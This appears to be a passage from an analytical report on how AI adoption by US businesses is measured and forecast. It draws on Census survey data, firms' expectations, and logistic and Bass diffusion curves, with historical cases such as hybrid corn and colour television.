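The share of businesses answering "do not know" has risen too. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts it at 13.9% after the renaming, up from Allen's 10 to 11% a year earlier, and notes that nobody has established a link between the renaming and the increase. These answers affect the measured adoption rate because businesses that don't know still count in the total. If 25% say yes and 13.9% don't know, AI users are 29% of the businesses that gave a definite answer. A further rise in "do not know" answers could make adoption appear to stall even if no firm stopped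 using AI.

### How much adopters use AI

In an adoption rate, a firm that tried a chatbot once last week counts the same as one that runs its customer service on AI. Evidence on how heavily AI is used suggests that most use is still light.

In the Real-Time Population Survey for November 2025, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their job, 35.2% had used it in the past week, and 12% had used it every day that week. Estimates of daily use vary between surveys, mostly because the surveys use different denominators. Gallup found in mid-2025 that 8% of all workers used AI daily, while Hartley and colleagues found in December that 33% of workers who use generative AI did so daily. The equivalent of the 33% figure in the Real-Time Population Survey is 29%.

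Daily use of AI at work grew by 32% over the year and use of any kind by 31%, so daily users remained about the same share of all users. Workers may still have been doing more with AI on the days they used it, which a question about frequency can't measure.

Use outside work is also uneven. Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) reports a July 2026 poll of 1,000 American adults in which 25.8% used AI every day and 26.5% never used it.

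The Atlanta Fed's AI questions are part of a larger project that Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) describe in *Firm Data on AI*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours. Most of them were chief executives or finance managers, so their own use is weak evidence of how much programmers or customer service staff use AI.

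About nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. This is less surprising given that the time spent using AI was only an hour and a half a week. If AI lets someone do three hours' work in that time, it saves them an hour and a half, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. An executive could easily miss an effect of that size in a whole firm's sales per employee.

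The Census Bureau's respondents also reported few effects. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it and 2.0% said AI had decreased it. The answers were nearly the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, but most businesses in both surveys weren't using it.

Most firms that use AI use it for only a few kinds of work. The Census Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Two-thirds of users relied on AI only to help people with tasks, not to replace them or create new tasks. Firms that used AI in more functions performed better commercially, but they were also more likely to report that AI had reduced employment.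 These are correlations, and firms that perform well may simply have more money to spend on AI.

Spending is even more uneven than hours. In September 2026, the median business on Ramp that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, less than a typical individual chatbot subscription. The median firm among the top 1% of spenders spent $9,568, about 600 times as much. Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending he could assign to a department, and customer service teams for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Heavy use may therefore be starting to spread beyond programming.

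Spending can understate growth in use because prices are falling. In the four weeks to 23 October, the amount of text that firms in a smaller Ramp sample processed with AI models rose by 37.1%, while their spending on it rose by 8.9%. A forecaster who measured use by the amount of text might overstate the economic effect, though, because firms could be using cheap models for tasks they previously thought weren't worth paying for.

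*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) found that use of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, grew both because new organisations joined and because existing ones used it more. The study linked accounts to workers' roles and their messages up to March 2026. Among listed American companies, adopters tended to be larger and more valuable, and to spend more on research and administration. All three researchers are affiliated with OpenAI, and the data cover only organisations that bought its business product, so they can't show whether AI use is growing in the same way at the typical firm.

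A large part of the workforce uses AI lightly, while a small group of firms uses it very heavily. Further growth in the adoption rate will mostly add light users, at least at first. If AI has a visible effect on national productivity in the next few years, that effect will have to come mainly from existing users doing more with AI, which the best-known adoption figures don't measure.

### Firms' expectations as forecasts

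Each time the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, it also asks whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Their answers are among the few forecasts of AI diffusion that anyone can already check against actual use.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares these expectations with later use between 2023 and 2026. At first, adoption was slower than businesses expected, then it was faster, and most recently it was close to what they expected. According to TechInformed's account of the paper, businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%.

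On average, the expectations were within two percentage points of actual use, but accuracy varied greatly between industries, according to *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of the paper. An error of two points can be large relative to actual use, because only 4 to 10% of businesses used AI for much of this period. For example, a forecast of 6% would be 50% too high if actual use were 4%.

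Expectations were still useful for spotting a change in direction. The think tank EIG points out that the share of businesses expecting to use AI started to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old trend. Actual use picked up about six months later. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were using it.

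The best-known recent forecast comes from the bureau's detailed survey in the winter of 2025–26, when 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to use it within six months. The firms answered between November and January, so their six months ended between May and July. Average use in the surveys for those three months was about 21%, so the forecast was roughly one point too high. A conference poster by Bonney and colleagues dates the 22% to autumn 2026, which is later than the firms' six months and would make the forecast two to three points too low.

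The table compares the firms' forecast with three simple alternatives that anyone could have calculated at the time. Two continue the growth the Census Bureau measured with its old question in the year to September 2025.

| Forecast for May–July 2026 | Predicted use | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18% | 3 points too low |
| Same growth in percentage points as before (3.9 a year) | 20% | 1 point too low |
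| Firms' own expectations | 22% | 1 point too high |
| Same percentage growth as before (68% a year) | 23% | 2 points too high |

The firms' forecasts were clearly more accurate than assuming no change, but about as accurate as extending a straight-line trend. One six-month period can't show which method is better in general.

Later expectations were too low. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), in surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026, 20 to 23% of businesses expected to use AI within six months. The last of those forecasts were for September to early November, when 23.8 to 25.0% of businesses actually used AI, though the last two surveys in that period used the "Super Intelligence" wording.

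*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025, 14% of businesses expected to be using AI to produce goods or services within six months. Nobody can check how accurate those expectations were, because the bureau changed its survey question soon afterward, before the six months were up.

National averages can also be right when many individual answers are wrong. If one firm expects to adopt AI and doesn't, while another adopts it unexpectedly, the two errors cancel. The averages can therefore still be useful for forecasting national adoption over six months, but there is less reason to trust what firms in a single industry expect. Businesses in finance and professional services, two of the heaviest users of AI, underestimated how much their AI use would grow between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

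### The "slowdown" of 2025

In September 2025, the asset manager Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data on AI use by firms with at least 250 employees. The share using AI had peaked at about 14% that summer and then fallen to about 12%. Gizmodo and others reported that adoption at large companies was falling, contrary to the AI industry's claims.

A year later, the figure for the same group of firms was about 40%. That doesn't disprove the dip, because most of the difference between 12% and 40% could come from the wider question. But the change of wording can't explain the rise in adoption by large firms from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October, because both figures come from the new question.

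The dip may well have been real. Large firms are only about 2% of the businesses surveyed, or around 440 per round, so a single reading for them has a margin of error of roughly three points either way. Apollo's chart averaged six surveys, which narrows the margin to a little over one point, and the fall was about two points. Other data from 2025 also showed a slowdown. Allen finds that adoption slowed around the second quarter in most of the large industries he examined, and *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that Ramp's index was levelling off after ten months of growth.

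It was a mistake to treat a pause of a few months as the start of a decline or a sign that adoption had leveled off for good. More businesses still planned to use AI than were using it, which suggested that adoption would keep rising. The old survey question also left out most of the office work in which large firms were finding uses for AI, so even a correct reading of the chart would have missed much of their AI use.

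### What executives expect by 2028

Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives how AI would affect their firms over the next three years. Executives across the four countries expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75 percentage points a year. This annual gain is about twice Santaniello and Moroz's estimate and well below Anthropic's.

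While 69% of firms already used AI, only 75% of the executives expected their firms to be using it within three years. Most of the productivity gain they predict must therefore come from deeper use rather than from new adopters. About nine in ten had seen no effect on productivity in the previous three years, so they are forecasting a sharp change from what they have experienced.

American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, whereas executives expected a 0.7% cut. The two figures aren't entirely comparable, because the executives' figure is an average across four countries. Executives' answers carry more weight because they decide how many people to hire, but they also have more reason to tell a survey that AI will make the company leaner.

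Yotzov and colleagues argue for surveying executives because they know their own firms, and because combining their answers gathers knowledge that no single forecaster has. The record on six-month expectations gives that argument some support, but only for whether firms will use AI. Firms' judgments about its effects have been less reliable. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI between 2016 and 2018 with later changes in their industries. Productivity grew faster in industries where firms wanted to expand their range of products, but labour's contribution to output growth didn't fall by a statistically significant amount where firms wanted to automate labour. Some firms may have achieved their aims without it showing in the data, which covered whole industries.

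The executives' forecasts run until the winter of 2028–29. They will be harder to score than the Census expectations, because executives will have to judge how much of any change in sales per employee came from AI rather than from prices, demand or other causes. The adoption forecast will be easier to check if the survey still includes the same question.

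## Adoption curves of earlier technologies

Firms' reported plans can help forecast AI adoption over the next six months, and perhaps the next three years. To look further ahead, forecasters usually turn to technologies that have finished spreading. The share of people or firms using a successful technology tends to follow an S-curve up to some ceiling. If AI adoption does too, forecasters might be able to estimate the rest of the curve from its first few years.

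### Why adoption speeds up and then slows down

One explanation is that people copy adopters. Suppose farmers learn about a new seed only by talking to somebody who has planted it. When 1% of farmers use the seed, almost every conversation is between two people who don't. When 99% use it, hardly anyone is left to persuade. A chance meeting is about 25 times as likely to bring a user and a non-user together when half of farmers use the seed as when 1% or 99% do, so adoption is fastest in the middle.

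The rival explanation is that some adopters gain more than others. Suppose 100 firms all know about a new machine. It would save five of them more than $50,000 a year, 20 of them $40,000 to $50,000, 50 of them $30,000 to $40,000, 20 of them $20,000 to $30,000, and the last five $10,000 to $20,000. If the machine costs $50,000 a year at first and gets $10,000 cheaper every year, the number of firms using it rises from 5 to 25, 75, 95 and then 100. This is also an S-curve, although no firm copied another.

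The economic historian Paul David came to this explanation by studying the mechanical reaper, a harvesting machine that spread through the American Midwest before the Civil War. David (2003) recounts in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* that farmers with the most grain bought reapers first. Reapers had to become cheaper relative to hired labour, and the inventor had to improve the design, before smaller farmers were persuaded, because hearing about the machine wasn't enough.

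Early internet use also fits the idea that adopters differ. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reinterpret data on 86,879 US business sites in 2000. Email and web browsing were more common in less populated areas, where cheap long-distance communication was worth more. Complex systems for running internal operations were more common in big cities, where firms could find the experts they needed to reorganise around these systems. So the same technology can spread differently depending on what people use it for.

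The two explanations call for different forecasts. If copying drives adoption, past growth is a good guide to future growth, because every new user can persuade others. If differences in how much people gain drive it, a forecaster has to predict the technology's price and quality, and estimate how much it would help the people who don't use it yet. Adoption could stall when the price stops falling or jump when a better version comes out. The gains of early adopters would also be a poor guide to everyone else's, since the people who benefit most buy first. AI's price and abilities are changing quickly, so extrapolating from its early growth is much riskier if differences in gains matter most.

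The shape of the curve can't show which explanation is right, because David shows that several mechanisms lead to the same equation. In one of them, no firm ever switches methods. Firms that start out with the cheaper method earn higher profits and expand faster, until they produce most of the industry's output.

### The logistic and Bass equations

The most common S-curve is the logistic:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

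P(t) is the share of people or firms using the technology at time t, usually measured in years. K is the ceiling, b is the speed of adoption, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. The constant e is about 2.718. Adoption grows at a rate of bP(K − P)/K, so it depends on how many people or firms already use the technology and how many have yet to adopt it. Growth is fastest when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

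Rearranging the equation makes it easier to fit to data:

ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which compares the number of people who have adopted with the number who have not yet adopted but eventually will. If adoption is logistic, the log-odds rise by the same amount, b, every year, so a forecaster can extend a straight line. But the forecaster must first choose K to calculate the log-odds.

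A logistic curve also can't start from zero, since with no users there is nobody to copy. The marketing scholar Frank Bass solved this by adding people who buy without being influenced by others. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing research notes, gives his equation in a form equivalent to this one:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which that share is growing, so the left-hand side is the rate at which the remaining buyers are making their first purchase. The coefficient p measures buying that doesn't depend on earlier buyers, and q measures imitation. If m is the total number of eventual buyers, mF(t) of them have bought by time t.

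Typical estimates for the Bass model are about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. At launch, the remaining buyers purchase at a rate of 3% a year. Once half have bought, the rate is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year. The product reaches half its eventual buyers after about six and a half years. If p is zero, the Bass curve becomes logistic. A high q doesn't prove that people copied each other, because a falling price could produce the same sales record.

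### Hybrid corn

The economist Zvi Griliches made the logistic curve a standard tool for studying technology with *Hybrid Corn* (1957), which fitted the curve to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 US states and 132 smaller districts. Breeders make hybrid seed by crossing inbred plants. They had to develop separate varieties for different climates and soils, so Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing.

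He summarised each area's history in three numbers: the date when adoption reached 10% of its ceiling, the speed b, and the ceiling. The table gives his estimates for five states, along with the time each speed implies for adoption to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

| State | Reached 10% of ceiling | Speed (b) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
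| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 10 | 94% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 10 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 9 | 80% |

Griliches attributed most of these differences to profit. Seed companies first developed hybrids for areas where they could sell the most seed, so southern farmers had no good hybrids until the mid-1940s. Once seed was available, farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids raised yields by about 15 to 20% everywhere, which meant 7.5 to 10 extra bushels on an acre that had produced 50, but only 3 to 4 on an acre that had produced 20.

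Profit also affected the ceiling on adoption. Switching was profitable for every farmer where the average gain was large, but where it was small, some would have lost money, so they ktheir old seed. Two measures of profitability, the yield before hybrids and the number of acres of corn per farm, explained 71% of the variation in ceilings between states. At district level, they explained only 39%, even with a measure of farm capital added.

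Griliches's curves fit very well, but that may be partly because of how he and the government prepared the data. He chose each ceiling by eye, adjusting it until the points formed a straight line on special graph paper, and he left out observations below 5% or above 95% of the ceiling. The officials who estimated the acreage had instructions that he summarised as "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." After reading their correspondence, he concluded that these instructions had made little difference.

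Later economists questioned his assumption that hybrids were clearly better from the start. In *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption*, Sutch (2011) argues that early sales owed more to a government publicity campaign run by Henry Wallace, the agriculture secretary, who had founded the largest hybrid seed company. A severe drought in 1936 then showed that one hybrid coped well with dry weather. The resulting sales paid for research that produced better seed, which gave other farmers a reason to switch.

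Meyers and Rhode (2021), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, quote Sutch's earlier calculation that hybrid corn seed wasn't worth its full price during the Depression. The seed cost about $3 an acre and farmers expected at most 32 cents a bushel, so hybrids had to yield about 9 extra bushels an acre to justify the price. In Iowa's field tests they yielded only 4 to 6 extra. Meyers and Rhode object that some farmers didn't pay full price, because sellers offered them seed for half a field and took payment out of the extra harvest. They also found that the price of hybrid seed fell from about 3.5 times that of ordinary seed in the late 1930s to 1.8 times in the mid-1950s. If seed was getting better and relatively cheaper, part of the S-curve in adoption came from changes in the product rather than from farmers slowly learning about it.

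Griliches (1998), in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, recalls that he wasn't entirely happy with a curve driven only by the passage of time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model in which adoption depended directly on profitability, which rose as hybrids improved and their price fell. Such a model would be more useful for forecasting AI adoption, but it would require forecasts of AI's price and quality.

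Hybrid corn spread much more slowly across the US as a whole than within Iowa. Hybrids covered about 0.1% of US corn acreage in 1933, 70% by about 1946, and 96.3% in 1960, according to Sutch. Iowa went from 10% to 90% in four years. The national figure combined states that started adopting hybrids up to 12 years apart, which stretched out the curve. A national average for AI could similarly rise slowly while individual industries change very fast.

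### Industrial firms, households and countries

The economist Edwin Mansfield extended the method to industry in 1961. Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* describes how Mansfield traced 12 innovations through the major firms in four industries. On average it took five to ten years, and often longer, for half of the firms to start using an important innovation. Mansfield fitted a logistic curve to each innovation and found that profitability and the size of the investment explained about nine-tenths of the variation in speed. The fit is impressive, but it rests on only 12 cases, and most of the innovations were expensive equipment, whereas a firm can try a chatbot for the price of a subscription.

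Mansfield also studied how fast firms moved all their work to a new technology after first adopting it. Among 30 American railroads that switched to diesel locomotives, more than 70% took over eight years to complete the change, and 10% took over 14. Use across an industry depends on both how many firms adopt a technology and how much of their work they move to it. If half of firms have adopted a technology and each uses it for half of the suitable work, it does a quarter of that work. Griliches's acreage figures reflect both adoption and extent of use, since few farmers planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it. A survey that counts firms using AI measures only how many have adopted it.

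Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, tested his equation on 11 long-lasting household products. It predicted the size and timing of peak sales well in historical data, which is easier than predicting a peak that hasn't happened yet. *The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketers, describes two situations in which the equation can be used for forecasting: when a company has already observed a few periods of sales, or when the new product is likely to sell like an existing one. Forecasters of AI have a few years of data, but they disagree about which older technology AI resembles.

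In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries to estimate that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that this lag was shorter for newer technologies. They attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in technology adoption.

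The 45-year figure is the average wait before a technology first arrives in a country, across rich and poor countries. It doesn't include the time from arrival to widespread use, so it shouldn't be used to forecast how long AI will take to spread through the US economy.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) distinguishes when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country uses it. In the paper's model, later arrival moves a country's adoption curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down. Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries, poor countries' delays in getting new technologies moved closer to those of rich countries, but the gap in intensity of use grew. They estimate that late arrival explains much of the growth in income gaps in the nineteenth century, and that differences in intensity explain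 the growth in the twentieth. Chatbots reached most countries within months, so differences in how intensively countries use AI will probably matter more than differences in when it arrives.

### How little the early data reveal about the ceiling

The Census Bureau's survey of AI use by US firms can show how these forecasts work. The share of businesses using AI was 17.3% in the two weeks ending 16 November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, 322 days (0.882 years) later. Earlier readings came from a narrower question, so they can't be part of the same curve.

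The table shows when two fitted logistic curves reach 45% of businesses, one with a ceiling of 100% and the other with a ceiling of 50%.

| Step | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds in November 2025 | ln(17.3 / 82.7) = −1.565 | ln(17.3 / 32.7) = −0.637 |
| Log-odds in October 2026 | ln(24.6 / 75.4) = −1.120 | ln(24.6 / 25.4) = −0.032 |
| Increase | 0.445 | 0.605 |
| Increase per year (b) | 0.445 / 0.882 = 0.504 | 0.605 / 0.882 = 0.686 |
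| Log-odds when 45% use AI | ln(45 / 55) = −0.201 | ln(45 / 5) = 2.197 |
| Increase still needed | 0.919 | 2.229 |
| Years after October 2026 | 0.919 / 0.504 = 1.82 | 2.229 / 0.686 = 3.25 |
| Date when 45% use AI | Mid-2028 (late July) | Turn of 2030 |

With a 100% ceiling, half of businesses use AI when the log-odds reach zero, which takes another 1.120 / 0.504 = 2.22 years, until around the end of 2028. With a 50% ceiling, adoption approaches half of businesses but never reaches it.

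Both curves pass exactly through the two readings, and so would a curve with any other ceiling above 24.6%. More readings give only limited help in choosing between them. The next table shows the share of businesses using AI on four such curves, including the share in April 2026, when the survey measured 19.8%.

| Ceiling | April 2026 | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
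| 30% | 20.9% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 20.4% | 32.9% | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| 75% | 20.3% | 34.4% | 44.7% | 61.2% |
| 100% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 47.2% | 71.0% |

In April 2026, the curves with ceilings of 50% and 100% are only 0.2 points apart. The survey's readings can vary by much more than that, so they can't distinguish between the two curves. The gap will still be only about two points in October 2027. It will reach 24 points by October 2030, but that is too late to help much with a forecast for 2030.

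The data are evidence against a very low ceiling. If the ceiling were 30%, adoption would have been slowing since it passed the midpoint of 15%, before the first reading. Instead it sped up, rising 2.5 points in the 20 weeks to early April and 2.9 points in the 14 weeks to early October. Early data can therefore suggest that adoption hasn't passed its midpoint, but they can't show how far away the midpoint is.

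Small errors in the readings also shift the forecast. The curve with a 100% ceiling reaches 50% in about June 2029 if the true figure for October 2026 was one percentage point lower, or August 2028 if it was one point higher.

Griliches could estimate ceilings because he was working near the end of hybrid corn's spread. AI forecasters need another basis for theirs, such as an estimate of how many businesses would profit from using AI. The ceiling may also change as the technology improves. Griliches expected the ceilings for corn to change as breeders produced better hybrids, and Metcalfe points out that a rising ceiling can produce one S-curve on top of another. If today's AI models are good enough for law firms but not for restaurants, the ceiling may be well below 100%, and next year's models may raise it.

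### Successful technologies and convenient start dates

Most adoption curves describe technologies that succeeded. Griliches studied a seed that took over American corn farming, and Mansfield studied important innovations that most major firms eventually adopted. David notes that economists and their critics in rural sociology treated innovations as better than the old methods from the start. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* lists failed products among the subjects researchers still need to cover.

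Studying only successful technologies can make a forecast too high. Suppose ten technologies each reach 20% of firms, then four stop there and six go on to 90%. A historian who studies only the six would conclude that a technology at 20% will reach 90%, but the average for all ten is 62%. AI already has users, but its adoption could still level off sooner than that of the famous examples, in firms as a whole or for particular uses. Forecasters can't estimate how likely that is from successes alone.

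The choice of start date causes a separate problem. A logistic curve has no beginning, because it gets ever closer to zero as one goes back in time. Historians therefore have to pick a date, and they usually do so after they know which event mattered. Hybrid corn has several plausible ones:

| Start date | Years until 70% of US corn acreage (about 1946) |
|---|---|
| 1908: a breeder proposes crossing inbred lines | 38 |
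| 1918: another breeder finds a practical way to produce the seed | 28 |
| 1925: Wallace's hybrid goes on sale | 21 |
| 1933: the government starts measuring its use | 13 |
| 1936: Iowa reaches 10% | 10 |

In 1933, the technique for producing hybrid corn was 15 years old, but hybrids grew on only 0.1% of the country's corn acreage, and an observer might reasonably have called them a failure. An adoption curve that starts in 1936 omits that slow period.

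The time between a product's development and its launch can help forecast its adoption. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that this period was often long for household products. Products with a longer delay tended to have a lower p in the Bass equation and to reach peak sales later. Including the delay significantly improved forecasts made early in a product's life.

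How fast AI appears to have spread also depends on the start date. A quarter of US businesses were using it about four years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, or about nine years after researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Census survey covers all kinds of AI, so one could also start with much older machine learning.

Griliches's rule, which dates the start of adoption to when it reaches 10% of its ceiling, is more consistent but also depends on the ceiling. Extending the two Census curves backwards puts AI's start in August 2024 if the ceiling is 100% and in August 2023 if it is 50%. By the same rule, AI's speed would be close to that of hybrid corn in Georgia with the 100% ceiling and about a third faster with the 50% ceiling. This still compares the share of businesses that use AI at all with the share of land planted with hybrid seed,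 so AI would look slower if the survey measured how much of their work businesses do with it.

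## Forecasts from adoption curves and how they turned out

Frank Bass's equation predicted the sales peaks of eleven household products well, but those sales had already happened. *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* also used it to make a long-range forecast for colour television, which was still spreading. Others had been forecasting sales of colour sets for more than a decade, with poor results both before and after the product took off.

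In early 1956 David Sarnoff, the chairman of the electronics company RCA, predicted that Americans would have up to 1.5 million colour television sets in operation by the middle of the year. Later that year, Time's *Faded Rainbow* (1956) reported that they had no more than 75,000, compared with about 40 million black-and-white sets. The top of Sarnoff's range was at least 20 times too high. His company sold colour sets, and he wasn't fitting a curve. But the sets didn't work well enough yet, and the president of General Electric said that anyone who had one almost needed a live-in engineer. A forecaster who borrowed the adoption curve of black-and-white television would therefore probably have made the same mistake as Sarnoff.

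The magazine called colour television the biggest industrial flop of the year, which would also have been wrong as a long-term forecast. In November 1966, *The Color Television Industry* (Ward, 1966) projected that manufacturers would make 4.5 to 4.7 million colour sets that year, 80% more than the year before. It forecast sales of 6.5 to 7 million for 1967, partly because few households had a colour set and demand tends to spread fast in the early stages. Manufacturers were counting on more than 7 million.

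They soon cut their estimates by a million. Time's *Color TV* (1967) gives the high price as the main reason, and notes that one company offered a set for $299 and sold 65% more in the first half of the year than in the same months of 1966. In September 1968 the trade magazine Mart (1968) forecast sales of 6 million for the year, still below Ward's range for 1967. Ward was right that most households had not yet bought a color set, but many were apparently waiting for a cheaper one.

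### Estimated and assumed ceilings

Forecasters who fit the Bass equation early in a product's life tend to underestimate its ceiling, the number of people who will eventually buy it. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, point out that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have already adopted. They refitted the equation to data on twelve innovations, adding later observations each time. On average, when the number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%. If that pattern held while adoption doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by about 40%.

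Van den Bulte and Lilien then simulated sales that followed the Bass equation exactly, and the estimates still drifted. They attribute the drift to the data, which contain too little information to determine the equation's three unknowns. Under realistic conditions, a forecaster could underestimate both the ceiling and the coefficient for independent buying by 20%, and overestimate the coefficient for imitation by 30%.

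Suppose a product will eventually have 100 million buyers and has the typical Bass coefficients, 0.03 and 0.38. Its sales will peak after 6.2 years at 11.1 million a year. A forecaster who makes all three errors would predict a peak after 5.8 years at 10.9 million a year, but only 80 million eventual buyers. A forecast can therefore be nearly right about the peak and still be far too low about how widely the product will spread.

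*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction, depending on how skewed the adoption curve is, so forecasters can't fix the problem by applying a standard correction to every estimate.

Another approach is to assume that everyone will eventually adopt, which can make a forecast much too high. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites government survey figures showing that 25% of employed Americans used a computer at work in 1984 and 37% in 1989. The table extends two logistic curves through those two points, one with a ceiling of 100% and the other with 60%.

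| Workers using a computer at work | 1993 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Curve with a 100% ceiling | 48% | 74% |
| Curve with a 60% ceiling | 45% | 56% |
| Actual | 46% | 56% |

Both curves forecast 1993 well, so a forecaster checking them that year would have had little reason to prefer one over the other. By 2003, the curve with the 100% ceiling was 18 points too high. The 60% ceiling comes from hindsight, and nobody in 1989 could have derived it from two readings.

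A forecast of internet use at work would have gone wrong more quickly. The share of workers using the internet at work rose from 16% in 1997 to 42% in 2001. A logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, fitted to those two figures, would have predicted 59% by 2003, but the share was still 42% that year.

*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) surveys more elaborate versions of the Bass model that add prices, successive generations of a product, and randomness. Including prices would have been useful for colour television. But when Van den Bulte and Lilien made the model more flexible for six innovations, the estimates drifted more, because each addition requires estimating another number from the same few observations.

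Forecasters can also use data on a related technology. Slides published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describe how Meade and Islam used countries' adoption of one technology to forecast their adoption of another, with fax machines and mobile phones as the example. The slides list the built-in ceiling among the strengths of adoption curves. The ceiling stops a forecast from growing forever, but it is also the number that is hardest to estimate from early data.

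### ChatGPT against a century of household technologies

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, from mid-2025, also uses data on the adoption of older technologies. It takes a chart of US household adoption, measures how long electricity, telephones, microwaves and other products took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households, and fits a trend line for each level. The time to reach 70% fell from around 40 years for technologies introduced in 1900 to around 17 years for those introduced in 2000.

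The trends, extended to 2022, when ChatGPT came out, implied that a new technology would take about 8 years to reach 10% adoption, 10.5 to reach 30%, 12 to reach 50% and 13 to reach 70%. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10% of Americans, and about six months more to reach 30%. Epoch AI concludes that AI has probably spread faster than almost any earlier technology.

ChatGPT clearly spread faster than the trend, but the comparison is loose because anyone with a browser can try a chatbot for free, while a household had to buy a microwave. Epoch AI estimates that only 7.4% of Americans used ChatGPT daily in March 2025, assuming that the US share of users matches its share of visits to the website. The trends also include only products that eventually reached 70% of households, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a new product is to get that far.

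The time technologies took to reach 10% of households showed no downward trend. Newer technologies reached most households sooner because they spread faster after that point. ChatGPT's fast start was therefore exceptional, since earlier technologies had shown no acceleration at that stage, and it is weak evidence about the later stages.

Taken literally, the forecast has AI reaching 70% in late 2035. But the trends also imply that going from 10% to 70% takes only five years, and five years from when ChatGPT actually reached 10% is late 2029. Whether either date is right depends on what counts as adoption. In the July 2026 Verasight poll, about three-quarters of American adults used AI at least sometimes, already above 70%, but only about a quarter used it every day.

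Epoch AI also fitted an S-curve to Ramp's records of which businesses pay for AI, reweighted to match the national mix of industries. The share of businesses paying was approaching 40% in mid-2025, and the curve reached about 80% by 2028. A logistic curve with a 100% ceiling that starts at 40% in mid-2025 would be at about 63% in October 2026 if it reached 80% at the start of 2028, and about 56% if it reached 80% at the end of that year. Ramp's index for October 2026 was 56.8%.

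So the forecast is roughly on schedule for the end of 2028, though this check makes it look a little more accurate than it is, because Ramp's published index isn't reweighted and its customers include many technology and finance companies, which buy more AI. A new curve through the index's readings for September 2025 and September 2026 reaches 80% in early 2029, again assuming a 100% ceiling.

80% by 2028 looks much too high as a forecast for American businesses in general. The Census Bureau found that about 25% were using AI in the autumn of 2026, and even the fastest curve fitted to its data in the previous section reaches only 47% in October 2028. Epoch AI was itself wary of relying on Ramp's customers, and the choice of sample affects this forecast more than the choice of curve.

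### When AI's clock starts

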